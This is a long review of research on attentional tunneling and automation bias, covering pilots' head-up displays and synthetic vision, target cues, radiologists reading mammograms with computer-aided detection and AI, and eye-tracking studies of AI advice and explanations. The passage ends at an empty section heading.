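Attentional capture, the drawing of attention to a cue, can be involuntary or voluntary. A flash or sudden movement can draw the eyes even when it has nothing to do with the task. The salience term in SEEV represents this effect. People also attend to a cue voluntarily because it has been useful, even if it is small and dull. If an arrow has always pointed to a target, people will follow it whether or not it flashes.

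In *attentional tunneling*, a person stays with one source of information so long that they miss events elsewhere, and this can happen without an overlay. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists dealing with a fault among the conditions that produce it, along with head-up displays, compelling 3D displays and complacency about automation. In a well-known example from 1972, an airliner's crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and the plane crashed into the Everglades.

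Wickens and Yeh (2018), in *Display Compellingness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, define tunneling as attending to a display for longer than models of visual scanning would prescribe while neglecting other information. A long look alone is not enough to show tunneling, since a pilot flying through cloud should spend most of the time looking at the main flight display. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, warn of a circular argument in which researchers call a display compelling because it resists interruption, then explain the resistance by saying that the display is compelling.

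Tunneling can also occur when people look no less at what they miss. The controllers who missed a conflict in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment had fixated the radar less, but a pilot with a head-up display may look straight at the runway and still take in only the symbols in front of it. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) discusses one explanation, which is that people attend to objects as well as to places. On this view, the symbols group into a single object that the pilot perceives separately from the world behind it, so the pilot must shift attention to get from one to the other, even though the eyes hardly move.

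This would explain why moving information farther away can help. In one set of simulator results, people had trouble using both an altitude readout and the path outside when the two were less than 8 degrees apart. The problem disappeared when the readout was farther from the path, possibly because moving their eyes between the two freed their attention from the symbols.

### Obstacles on the runway

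Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, had eight airline pilots fly approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, 18 with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. The simulated weather included low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. When an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the head-up display. Yet in all conditions, pilots kept to the approach path more accurately with the display.

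The 1980 study tested only eight pilots and, as Wickens and colleagues point out, did not test its result statistically. A later analysis of 22 studies gives a better idea of the size of the problem. It compared the same kinds of information shown on a head-up display and lower in the cockpit. Wickens and Yeh report that the head-up position was better overall across tasks. It made pilots slightly worse at detecting events only during landing, and the difference was statistically significant only for unexpected events. They conclude that the advantages far outweigh the disadvantages, and that training is probably a better way to address the disadvantages than changing the design.

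The result from driving is similar. *Does Workload Modulate the Effects* (2003) found that drivers responded more slowly to critical hazards when an in-vehicle display was low down than when it was head-up. A driver who has to read a display will see more of the road if the display is head-up. This comparison does not show that drivers with a head-up display notice hazards as well as drivers with nothing to read.

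*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) covers only events that pilots had not been told to expect. It pools mostly the same simulator studies as *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, and six of these were relevant to head-up displays. The table combines the miss rates from the two papers.

| Unexpected event | Missed with head-up display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
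| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| First such event for the pilot | 37% | 48% |
| Later event | 40% | 28% |

Only the differences for outside events and for later events are statistically significant. The third row is puzzling because, if head-up displays mainly hide surprises, they should increase misses most for the first event. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the comparison is unfair. Several of the studies without a head-up display gave pilots a highway in the sky on the instrument panel, which raises misses on its own, and none of the studies with a head-up display did. The table therefore supports the claim that pilots miss more events outside the window with a head-up display, but it can't show whether the increase is greatest for a complete surprise.

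Some of these misses may have nothing to do with attention. Bright symbols make an airplane behind them harder to see, which Wickens and Yeh treat as visual masking rather than tunneling. Pilots miss less, though they still miss some things, when designers use *scene-linked* symbols, which move with the objects they refer to. Masking does not explain this improvement, because a runway outline that stays on the real runway as the plane turns covers about as much of the view as a symbol fixed to the glass. The improvement makes more sense if scene-linked symbols group with the world outside, so that a pilot who attends to one also attends to the other.

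### A marked tank and an unmarked bomb

A target cue tells the user where to look, unlike a head-up display of speed and altitude, so it could both speed up a search and narrow it. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested both effects with 16 people, half of them military personnel. The participants sat in a virtual-reality room with hilly terrain on three walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines while wearing glasses that simulated a see-through helmet display. The participants also watched a bar on the display and pressed a button whenever it passed a marker.

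For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow pointed toward the target, and a frame appeared once the target came into view. Soldier targets never had a cue. The mines give the cleanest measure of cueing's benefit because they appeared both with and without cues. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, with about the same accuracy.

On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which was never cued and was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and they gave it more contrast with the terrain than the other targets. On ordinary trials, participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They reported 72% of the devices near an uncued soldier but only 53% of those near a cued tank.

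The experimenters decided where the cues appeared, so this result is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between people's checking and their errors would be. But the two kinds of trial also differed in whether they showed tanks or soldiers, which look different. If the tanks were easier to spot, they might have drawn attention away from the device even without an arrow.

It is also unclear whether the cue narrowed attention or just ended the search sooner. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so an arrow that led people quickly to the tank would leave them less time to find the device, even if they were attending just as broadly. The response times fit this explanation. Participants who reported a device near a tank found it faster than those who reported one near a soldier, which would happen if those who had not seen the device early reported the tank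 instead.

Still, anyone following the instructions should have looked around for a device before reporting a tank, and the arrow had already directed them to the right part of the terrain. Participants who missed the device either stopped searching too soon or failed to see a conspicuous object close to the one they were looking at. The experiment recorded head movements but not eye movements, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Requiring people to finish searching before they respond to a mark would help if they stopped too soon, but might do little if they looked and failed to see the device.

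In another experiment with target cues, sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. They again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. The less reliable cues were just as visible, so their appearance alone cannot explain the difference, and at least part of the capture must have been voluntary. A test with an unreliable prototype may therefore underestimate how much users of a more reliable finished product will miss.

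### Flying through a picture of the route

Synthetic vision gives pilots a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead, often with the route drawn as a highway in the sky. The picture resembles the view through the windshield but shows only what is in the system's data. In seven experiments that Wickens and Alexander summarized in 2009, a hazard such as a blimp or a drone was visible through the window but not shown on any cockpit display. According to Wickens and Yeh, pilots missed 52% of these hazards with synthetic vision and a highway, and 28% with conventional instruments. They usually kept to their route better with synthetic vision.

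Hooey and colleagues found a similar gap in ten studies of highway displays. Pilots with the display missed 45% of unexpected outside events, compared with 22% for pilots without it. The two reviews come from overlapping groups of researchers and probably share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews.

The displays in these experiments were on the instrument panel, below the window. Pilots may have missed the blimp simply because they were looking down, and Hooey and colleagues mention both less time looking outside and tunneling as likely reasons. In an experiment that Wickens and Yeh describe, the highway was on a head-up display, and the comparison group had conventional guidance in the same place. That removes most of the difference in where the eyes point, and the results were mixed:

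- Pilots with the highway noticed expected traffic more accurately, by 11%, but took 1.3 seconds longer.
- They took about 4 seconds longer to notice that the guidance symbols did not line up with the runway, a difference that was only marginally significant.
- They did better at noticing that the turnoff from the runway was blocked, but too few pilots faced this event for the difference to be significant.

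The large cost of highway displays on the instrument panel may therefore have more to do with looking less than with tunneling.

Iani and Wickens found a case in which the highway helped pilots notice something unexpected. Forty pilots flew three landing approaches in a simulator with a synthetic view of the terrain. Half had the highway (drawn as a tunnel of boxes), and the others got the same guidance as written headings and altitudes. During the last approach, a storm on a small map in the corner of the display changed direction. Afterward, 60% of the pilots with the highway reported noticing the change, compared with 20% of the others.

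The likely reason is that the highway made flying much easier. Pilots with it strayed an average of 15 meters from the route, compared with 203 meters for pilots without it, so they presumably had attention to spare for the map. The map was also on the same display as the highway, while the blimp was outside the window. An aid may free attention for other things on its own display while still drawing attention away from what is outside it.

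The pilots' reports came from memory. The display did not significantly affect their choice of route: 55% of the pilots with the highway stayed on the shorter route toward the storm, compared with 65% of the others. Route choice is an imperfect measure of error, because for half of the pilots the storm was not going to cross the shorter route.

### Precision, clutter and realism

Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared target cues on a helmet display with the same cues on a handheld one. When the display showed little else, the helmet display helped people find cued targets, but not uncued ones, better than the handheld display did, regardless of how precisely the cue gave the position. When the experimenters added information irrelevant to the task, people detected targets less well with the helmet display than with the handheld one, and this disadvantage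 grew with the amount of information they had to inspect.

A precise mark can also hide the evidence a person needs. In the experiment with the nuclear device, participants used the direction each tank or soldier faced to decide whether it was friendly. They were more accurate when the frame appeared at a fixed place on the display than when it appeared over the target. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a frame over the target could obscure such details. However, participants whose symbols were linked to the scene found more of the devices near soldiers. No cue was present on those trials, so the advantage must have come from the rest of the display, such as a compass scale aligned with the real horizon.

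Visual clutter does not always impair performance. Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, asked 18 military pilots to keep an aircraft level while moving their heads to aim a symbol on a helmet display. Aiming made the pilots worse at keeping the aircraft level, and they more often rolled it the wrong way, even when aiming took very little effort. Clutter affected neither task. The pilots did not have to search for anything, whereas in a search, extra symbols can cover the target or resemble it.

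The pilots also aimed less accurately when the aircraft was harder to keep level. If the helmet display had simply held their attention, their aiming should not have suffered. The two tasks seem to have drawn attention from each other. This is a milder problem than complete tunneling, but it affected a task the pilots were actively doing, so an overlay can impair performance even when nothing unexpected happens.

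More realistic pictures seem to increase people's reliance on cues. In the drone experiment, the military personnel relied more on the cues when the terrain looked more realistic, provided that the cues were reliable. Realistic terrain is a poor reason to trust an arrow, because it does not make the target recognition that produces the arrow more accurate.

The harm from a wrong overlay is harder to measure than the harm from an incomplete one. Hooey and colleagues pooled four studies in which air traffic control gave pilots an erroneous instruction, such as to turn onto an occupied taxiway. Pilots who also saw the instructed route drawn on a display missed 64% of the errors, and pilots without the drawing missed 65%, so drawing a wrong route did not make it more convincing overall. The drawing may even have helped when the instruction was possible to carry out but inappropriate. Pilots with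 the drawing missed 75% of those errors, compared with 86% for pilots without it. When a drawn route leads onto an occupied taxiway, a pilot who looks at both can see the conflict.

### AI suggestions in augmented reality

Augmented-reality headsets can overlay an AI system's suggestions on everyday surroundings. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search for a target among 48 objects in a room, using cues shown in a headset. As their title indicates, such cues can make a search fast and accurate but can also be too compelling, which is a problem when the automation is wrong.

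In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a headset displays a suggestion affects how often people accept a wrong one. Under time pressure, 32 people weighed several criteria to choose the best of four targets in a two-story building. An AI system suggested a target and was right 75% of the time. In one condition, an "X-ray" view showed the targets through the walls, in their real directions. In the other, the headset showed a flat map of each floor.

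The researchers had expected the X-ray view to leave people more capacity to question the AI, because it spares them the effort of matching each symbol on a map to the building around them. The X-ray view did help people connect the information to the physical space, but it also led them to rely on the AI less appropriately, mostly by accepting suggestions they should have rejected.

Tunneling is a possible explanation, but the study measured accuracy, response times, reliance and confidence, none of which shows what people attended to. Interviews pointed to other causes. Participants had trouble perceiving some of what the X-ray view showed, were misled about how near the targets were, and put more trust in suggestions that seemed to be part of the building. If the four targets were harder to compare in the X-ray view, people may have looked at all of them and followed the AI because they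 could not tell which was best. In that case, a clearer display of distance might help, but hiding the suggestion until people had compared the targets would not help much.

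## What do computer marks do to the search of a medical image?

A mark on a mammogram, the X-ray image used in breast screening, shows the reader where to look, much like the arrow that pointed to tanks but never to the nuclear device. The most important thing in the image may have no mark. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks features that could be cancer, such as masses and small calcium deposits, with a symbol or an outline. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, reports that CAD use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Newer AI systems also score how suspicious each marked region is.

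The reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall.

The critical test of whether computer marks do harm is how well readers find unmarked cancers. The aid doesn't direct readers to these cancers, and those who take the absence of a mark as a sign of health may search less carefully than they would without the aid. With a false mark, as with any false alarm, readers are at least led to look at the evidence against it.

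### Cancers without a mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which 50 readers assessed 180 cases with and without an aid. The aid had made no significant difference on average, but it had missed only about 16 cancers, so the researchers gave 20 of the readers 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers had 19 other readers assess them without the aid.

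| Cases | Correct decisions with aid | Correct decisions without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest for cancers with no marks, but readers with the aid recalled fewer women in every category, even when the aid had marked the cancer correctly. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with the aid may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers, about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers could be due to the missing marks.

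Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see, so the researchers excluded six, based on the opinions of six experienced readers who knew where the cancers were. Among the remaining cancers, readers detected 33% of the unmarked ones with the aid and 54% without it, but that comparison includes only five cancers.

Many of the readers did not notice how badly the aid was performing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, although that proportion had roughly doubled. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, users resume checking after a failure only if they notice it, and a missed cancer is hard to notice.

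Nobody tracked the readers' eyes, and Alberdi and colleagues considered two explanations. Readers may have paid less attention to images without marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, which resembles discounting. The aid typically put about two marks on each case, so an image with none could seem especially safe.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the original trial by comparing the same readers with and without the aid, avoiding the problem of different groups. It used the forms on which readers had noted each feature they found. With the aid, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to note a cancer feature that the aid had not marked correctly, and 1.6 points more likely to note one that it had. Both effects are statistically significant, but the reduction is much smaller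 than in the 2004 comparison, perhaps partly because the earlier cases were unusually difficult.

The evidence that false marks do harm is weaker. Readers were 12.3 points more likely to note a harmless spot when they could see a mark on it, and 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious. But this analysis covered only women with cancer, so it does not show how many healthy women the marks would have led readers to recall. Readers sometimes recalled a woman because of a harmless spot without identifying her cancer, but this happened equally often with and without the aid (196 times each).

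### Searching for something rare

Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Experts missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal screening than in a session where half the cases had cancer.

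Laboratory studies can test what marks do under these conditions, because volunteers can search thousands of images. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls, with and without marks. People who were given marks missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. A mark makes a target easier to find, so comparing these people with people who searched without marks is more informative.

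Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. They added a cancerous mass to real mammograms and trained volunteers to find it. In one experiment, 24 people searched without an aid, and in a second experiment, 24 people used an aid that drew a red box. The table shows how many cancers each group missed.

| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
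|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Aid, box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Aid, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, people with the aid missed unmarked cancers about two and a half times as often as people without an aid missed cancers. A box in the wrong place did less harm than no box at all, perhaps because people took any box as a sign that there was something to find. If the main problem were that a bright box captures attention, a misplaced box should have done the most harm.

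The response times also suggest that people with the aid stopped searching sooner when it drew no box. They took an average of 0.67 seconds to answer that a healthy image without a box had no cancer, compared with 0.93 seconds for healthy images in the experiment without an aid. Practice could explain some of this difference, since the people with the aid searched 5,000 images in which cancer was rare and the others searched 1,000.

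The result changed when the volunteers searched for a variety of masses, some benign. When targets were rare, they missed 20% of the cancers without an aid, 16% when the aid left the cancer unmarked, and 24% when it put a box in the wrong place. But people with the aid also reported far more masses that were not there, even when it drew no box (in 32% of these images, compared with 13% of healthy images without an aid). Someone who answers "yes" more often will miss fewer cancers without searching any better, so the miss rates alone may understate any harm from the aid.

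People cannot easily ignore the boxes. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning about the aid had little effect. A stronger warning not to use the aid reduced both misses and false alarms when the boxes were wrong. When cancers were rarer, the same warning reduced only false alarms. Errors remained more common with wrong boxes in every experiment, which suggests that some of the boxes' influence is involuntary.

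These volunteers were not radiologists, and most of their searches took a second or two. A radiologist looks at a mammogram for much longer and knows what healthy tissue looks like, so the effects may be larger or smaller in screening.

### Where radiologists look with AI

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. Each radiologist read mammograms from 150 women, both with and without a commercial AI system. Half of the women had cancer. The system put each examination in a risk category and scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Radiologists could switch on markers that showed these regions, with circles for soft-tissue lesions and diamonds for calcium deposits.

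| Average | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |

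The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. This area rose clearly, but the differences in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance.

The researchers counted tissue as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. By this measure, radiologists covered only about a ninth of the breast without AI, and their coverage fell by about a seventh with it. They did not necessarily ignore the rest, since peripheral vision can pick out a suspicious area before the eyes move to it. With the AI's markers, radiologists did not look at the cancers any sooner, but they looked at them for longer.

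This could simply be efficient search. Healthy tissue needs less time if an accurate aid has found nothing there, and the radiologists used that time on regions more likely to matter. In an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI. The radiologists would have done better if they had trusted it more.

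The same eye movements could also mean that the radiologists were neglecting unmarked regions, which would do harm only when the AI missed a cancer. The averages cannot distinguish these explanations, because unmarked tissue is usually healthy. To do that, researchers would have to compare how the same radiologists read cancers the AI missed, with and without AI, and record whether they looked at each one. The study's abstract gives no separate results for the cases the AI got wrong. The AI may have missed few cancers, since Wolfe noted that it could have caught every cancer at a setting that still cleared half of the healthy women.

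The researchers sorted the radiologists' misses by how they had looked at the cancer. In a *search error*, the reader never looks directly at the cancer. In a *recognition error*, the reader looks at it too briefly to recognize it, and in a *decision error*, the reader looks at it for longer but dismisses it. Neglect should produce more search errors. *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, reports no significant difference in any of the three between readings with and without AI. But the radiologists missed cancers in only 115 readings with AI and 165 without it, and the AI had probably flagged many of these cancers. A problem limited to unmarked cancers could therefore have gone undetected.

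Radiologists also spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium-high. In RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that a low score probably reassured them. Reading faster saves time when a woman is healthy, but it puts her at risk if she has a cancer that the AI has underrated.

### Cancers that the AI missed

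In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with an AI system that marked regions scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it falsely marked.

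Median sensitivity for the missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found 10 of the 14 unaided but only five or six with the AI. This is better evidence of harm than the 2004 comparison because the same readers saw the same cases both times. Any memory of the cancers should have helped them in the second round, when they had the AI.

The fixation rate changed much less. In these cases readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who think readers missed the cancers because they searched less. The few lost fixations may have been ones that would have landed on the cancer, but a rate for the whole image cannot show that. Readers could also have looked at the cancer as before and taken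 the absence of a mark as reassurance, which was the second explanation in the 2004 study.

Readers made fewer unnecessary recalls with AI in the 14 cases it had falsely marked, and specificity for these cases rose from 21% to 39%. In one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI showed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a harmless spot there without AI, but only two did with it. They may have taken the low scores as a sign that there was little to worry about.

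A general reluctance to recall women in the second round could produce both results, since it would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. If it did, sensitivity should also have fallen for the correctly marked cancers. The conference abstract doesn't report sensitivity for those cancers, although the researchers told Hall that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers fixated.

The readers' fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The abstract attributes this to the falsely marked cases, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes it to the missed cancers. Either way, a difference of 0.02 seconds is weak evidence of how carefully someone read an image.

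A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would also add marks, and readers took longer when there were more marks. The median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### Chest X-rays and colon scans

Marks do not always narrow a search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that simulated an AI system's output. The main analysis used X-rays in which a box correctly marked a lesion. With boxes, the radiologists' gaze reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, and they read for 4.9 seconds longer.

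All three radiologists read the X-rays first with boxes, then without them at least two weeks later. They may have looked more widely in the first session because the images were new to them. A study of colon CT scans, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), also found that marks drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner and made the readings longer.

The chest study included 12 X-rays in which the lesion had no box and there was no false box elsewhere. The radiologist with five years of experience found eight of these lesions in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. The other two radiologists found slightly more in the session with boxes (eight instead of seven, and seven instead of five). The radiologist who found fewer lesions with boxes also agreed with the boxes most often, in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the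 others.

On the correctly marked X-rays, this radiologist was also the fastest of the three and covered the least of the lungs, even without boxes. But without boxes, they found more of the 12 lesions than either colleague, so habitually looking only briefly cannot explain the misses. The radiologist may have looked even less when no box appeared, or may have dismissed lesions that had no box, but the main analysis of eye movements did not include these X-rays.

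### At once, on request or after a first reading

If marks interfere with the search, showing them later might prevent the harm. US rules for older CAD systems require radiologists to read the image without marks before they see it with them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared this order with other arrangements in two experiments with 20 volunteers each. One image in ten showed cancer.

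In the first experiment, the marks appeared either at once or only when people asked for them after giving a first answer. When marks were available on request, people asked for them on 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when marks appeared at once, mainly because they often didn't request marks that would have been correct. But their false alarm rate was also lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

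In the second experiment, people always gave a first answer before seeing the computer marks, and could then change it. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends showing the marks after a first answer in all clinical settings.

The benefit came from cancers in images where the aid had marked the wrong place. Neither delayed arrangement made a significant difference for cancers in images with no mark. But reading first also led people to miss more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% compared with 6% when the marks appeared immediately. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

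The 2004 study is another reason to doubt that the order alone protects readers. Readers with the aid had instructions to look at the films in the normal way before looking at its marks, which were on a separate sheet of paper. They still did worse on unmarked cancers than readers without the aid, although nobody enforced the order.

People may also search less carefully at first if they know that computer marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with non-experts in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*. According to Kunar, people covered less of the image in their first search when marks were going to follow than when they had no aid. Kunar doubts that this matters, because in another experiment people found more cancers when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared immediately. But that experiment had no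 condition without an aid, so people could have searched less carefully at first and still done better than with immediate marks.

In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists covered more of the breast before they switched on the markers than afterward, as one would expect if they searched for themselves and then used the markers to check particular spots. Their first search may still have been less thorough than a search without AI, since they already had the AI's risk category and knew that the markers were available. The same team is now using eye tracking to compare AI information shown only on request with AI information shown as soon as the radiologist opens a case.

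## Do AI recommendations and explanations draw attention away from the case itself?

A mark on a mammogram at least keeps the reader's eyes on the image. Many AI systems instead put their recommendation in a separate panel, often with a brief explanation. Reading the panel takes time that could go to the case itself, meaning the schedule, map, X-ray or program code that the decision is about. Designers add explanations to help people judge whether the advice is sound. An explanation can help by pointing people to the part of the case that would confirm or contradict the advice, but people may also read it and feel they have checked enough.

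### Advice on a nurses' schedule

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested an AI system with 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who plan shifts regularly, and four were nurses. The screen showed a shift plan for a ward of 22 fictitious nurses, a list of rules the plan broke, and six suggested changes, such as giving someone a day off. Participants accepted or declined each suggestion. They did this once with the suggestions alone and once with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The order varied between participants.

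Eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their gaze among three areas of interest. The table gives averages, and the p-values are for the differences in share.

| Area | Share without reasons | Share with reasons | Time without reasons | Time with reasons | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (and reasons) | 18.7% | 23.8% | 28 s | 42 s | .037 |
| Rule violations | 8.1% | 10.9% | 11 s | 16 s | .27 |
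| Shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% | 124 s | 104 s | .020 |

The reasons therefore increased the share of visual attention that participants gave to the advice and reduced the share they gave to the plan, although the plan still got about two-thirds. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed.

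Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking and served mainly as reassurance, but this is an interpretation that the significant tests do not establish. The reasons were inside the advice area, so reading them raised that area's share of viewing time even if planners checked the plan just as carefully. Total viewing time was almost the same in both versions, which suggests that reading the reasons did take time away from the plan. But a planner who knows that a change is meant to reduce overstaffing also knows which staffing number to look up, and may need less time to check it. The area of interest covered the whole plan, so it cannot show whether planners looked at the shifts in question.

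The unchanged acceptance rate doesn't settle the question either. Nobody scored whether the accepted suggestions were good, so participants' choices could have been better or worse even though the average rate was the same. Three participants had not noticed the reasons.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several types of data, found that explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These results only partly fit the idea that explanations mainly reassure people, which predicts that people will accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people catch errors, but it did not record where people looked.

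People can also read an explanation and misunderstand it. In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, each forecast had a shaded band around it that was wider when the forecast was more uncertain, but participants often chose the day with the highest band. A note on how to read the band did not prevent the mistake.

### Directions from a language model

Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, had 13 people play a computer game in which they searched connected rooms for victims whose health was declining. Players could see only the nearby part of the map. Each person played one 15-minute round without help and two with a language model. In the rounds with the model, pressing a key brought up directions in a chat window and showed the victims' health for five seconds.

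With the language model, people spent less time looking at the game and more time looking at the chat. The published estimates appear to be shares of fixation time. If so, the game's share fell by about 18 percentage points for novices and about 7 for experts. For novices, the chat's share rose by about 9 points, about half the drop in the game's share.

A computer program sorted the participants into "experts" and "novices" by how well they tracked moving objects and found targets in two short tests, so the experts had better visual attention but not necessarily any experience of rescue work. Oveisi and Manjunatha think the experts kept checking the directions against the map, which they call a "verification loop". Experts did make more additional fixations than novices when they had the model's help. But a person also has to look at the map to follow a direction, for example to find a door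 to the north, and an eye tracker can't distinguish that from checking the direction.

With the language model, people looked less at the map but earned more points and rescued more victims per step. They did not rescue significantly more victims in total. The game took away points for picking up a decoy or a victim who had already died, so the higher scores may come partly from avoiding these mistakes. Seeing the victims' health, which was hidden in the round without help, may also have contributed.

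The experimenters did not deliberately include wrong directions. The experts therefore had few errors to catch by paying extra attention to the map, and the help did not improve their performance significantly more than the novices'. With only 13 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

### Explanations that point to the evidence

The reasons in the nurse-scheduling study explained what a change would achieve, but an explanation can also show people what to look at. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, to judge whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The experimenters had prepared the AI's advice and made it wrong for six of the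 X-rays.

Half of the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card did not include a diagnosis or the AI's confidence. The other participants saw only the advice.

When the advice was wrong, people with access to the card moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for people without access. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. The X-ray's share of their decision time did not change, because they took longer overall. The card therefore seems to have added to their inspection of the X-ray without replacing any of it. Both effects were smaller when the advice was right.

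People correctly rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time with the card (95 of about 168) and 51.2% without it (86 of about 168). This difference is too small to show that the card improved decisions. Looking back and forth more between the advice and the image may also reflect uncertainty, since someone can do this repeatedly without resolving a conflict.

### Unsafe advice in intensive care

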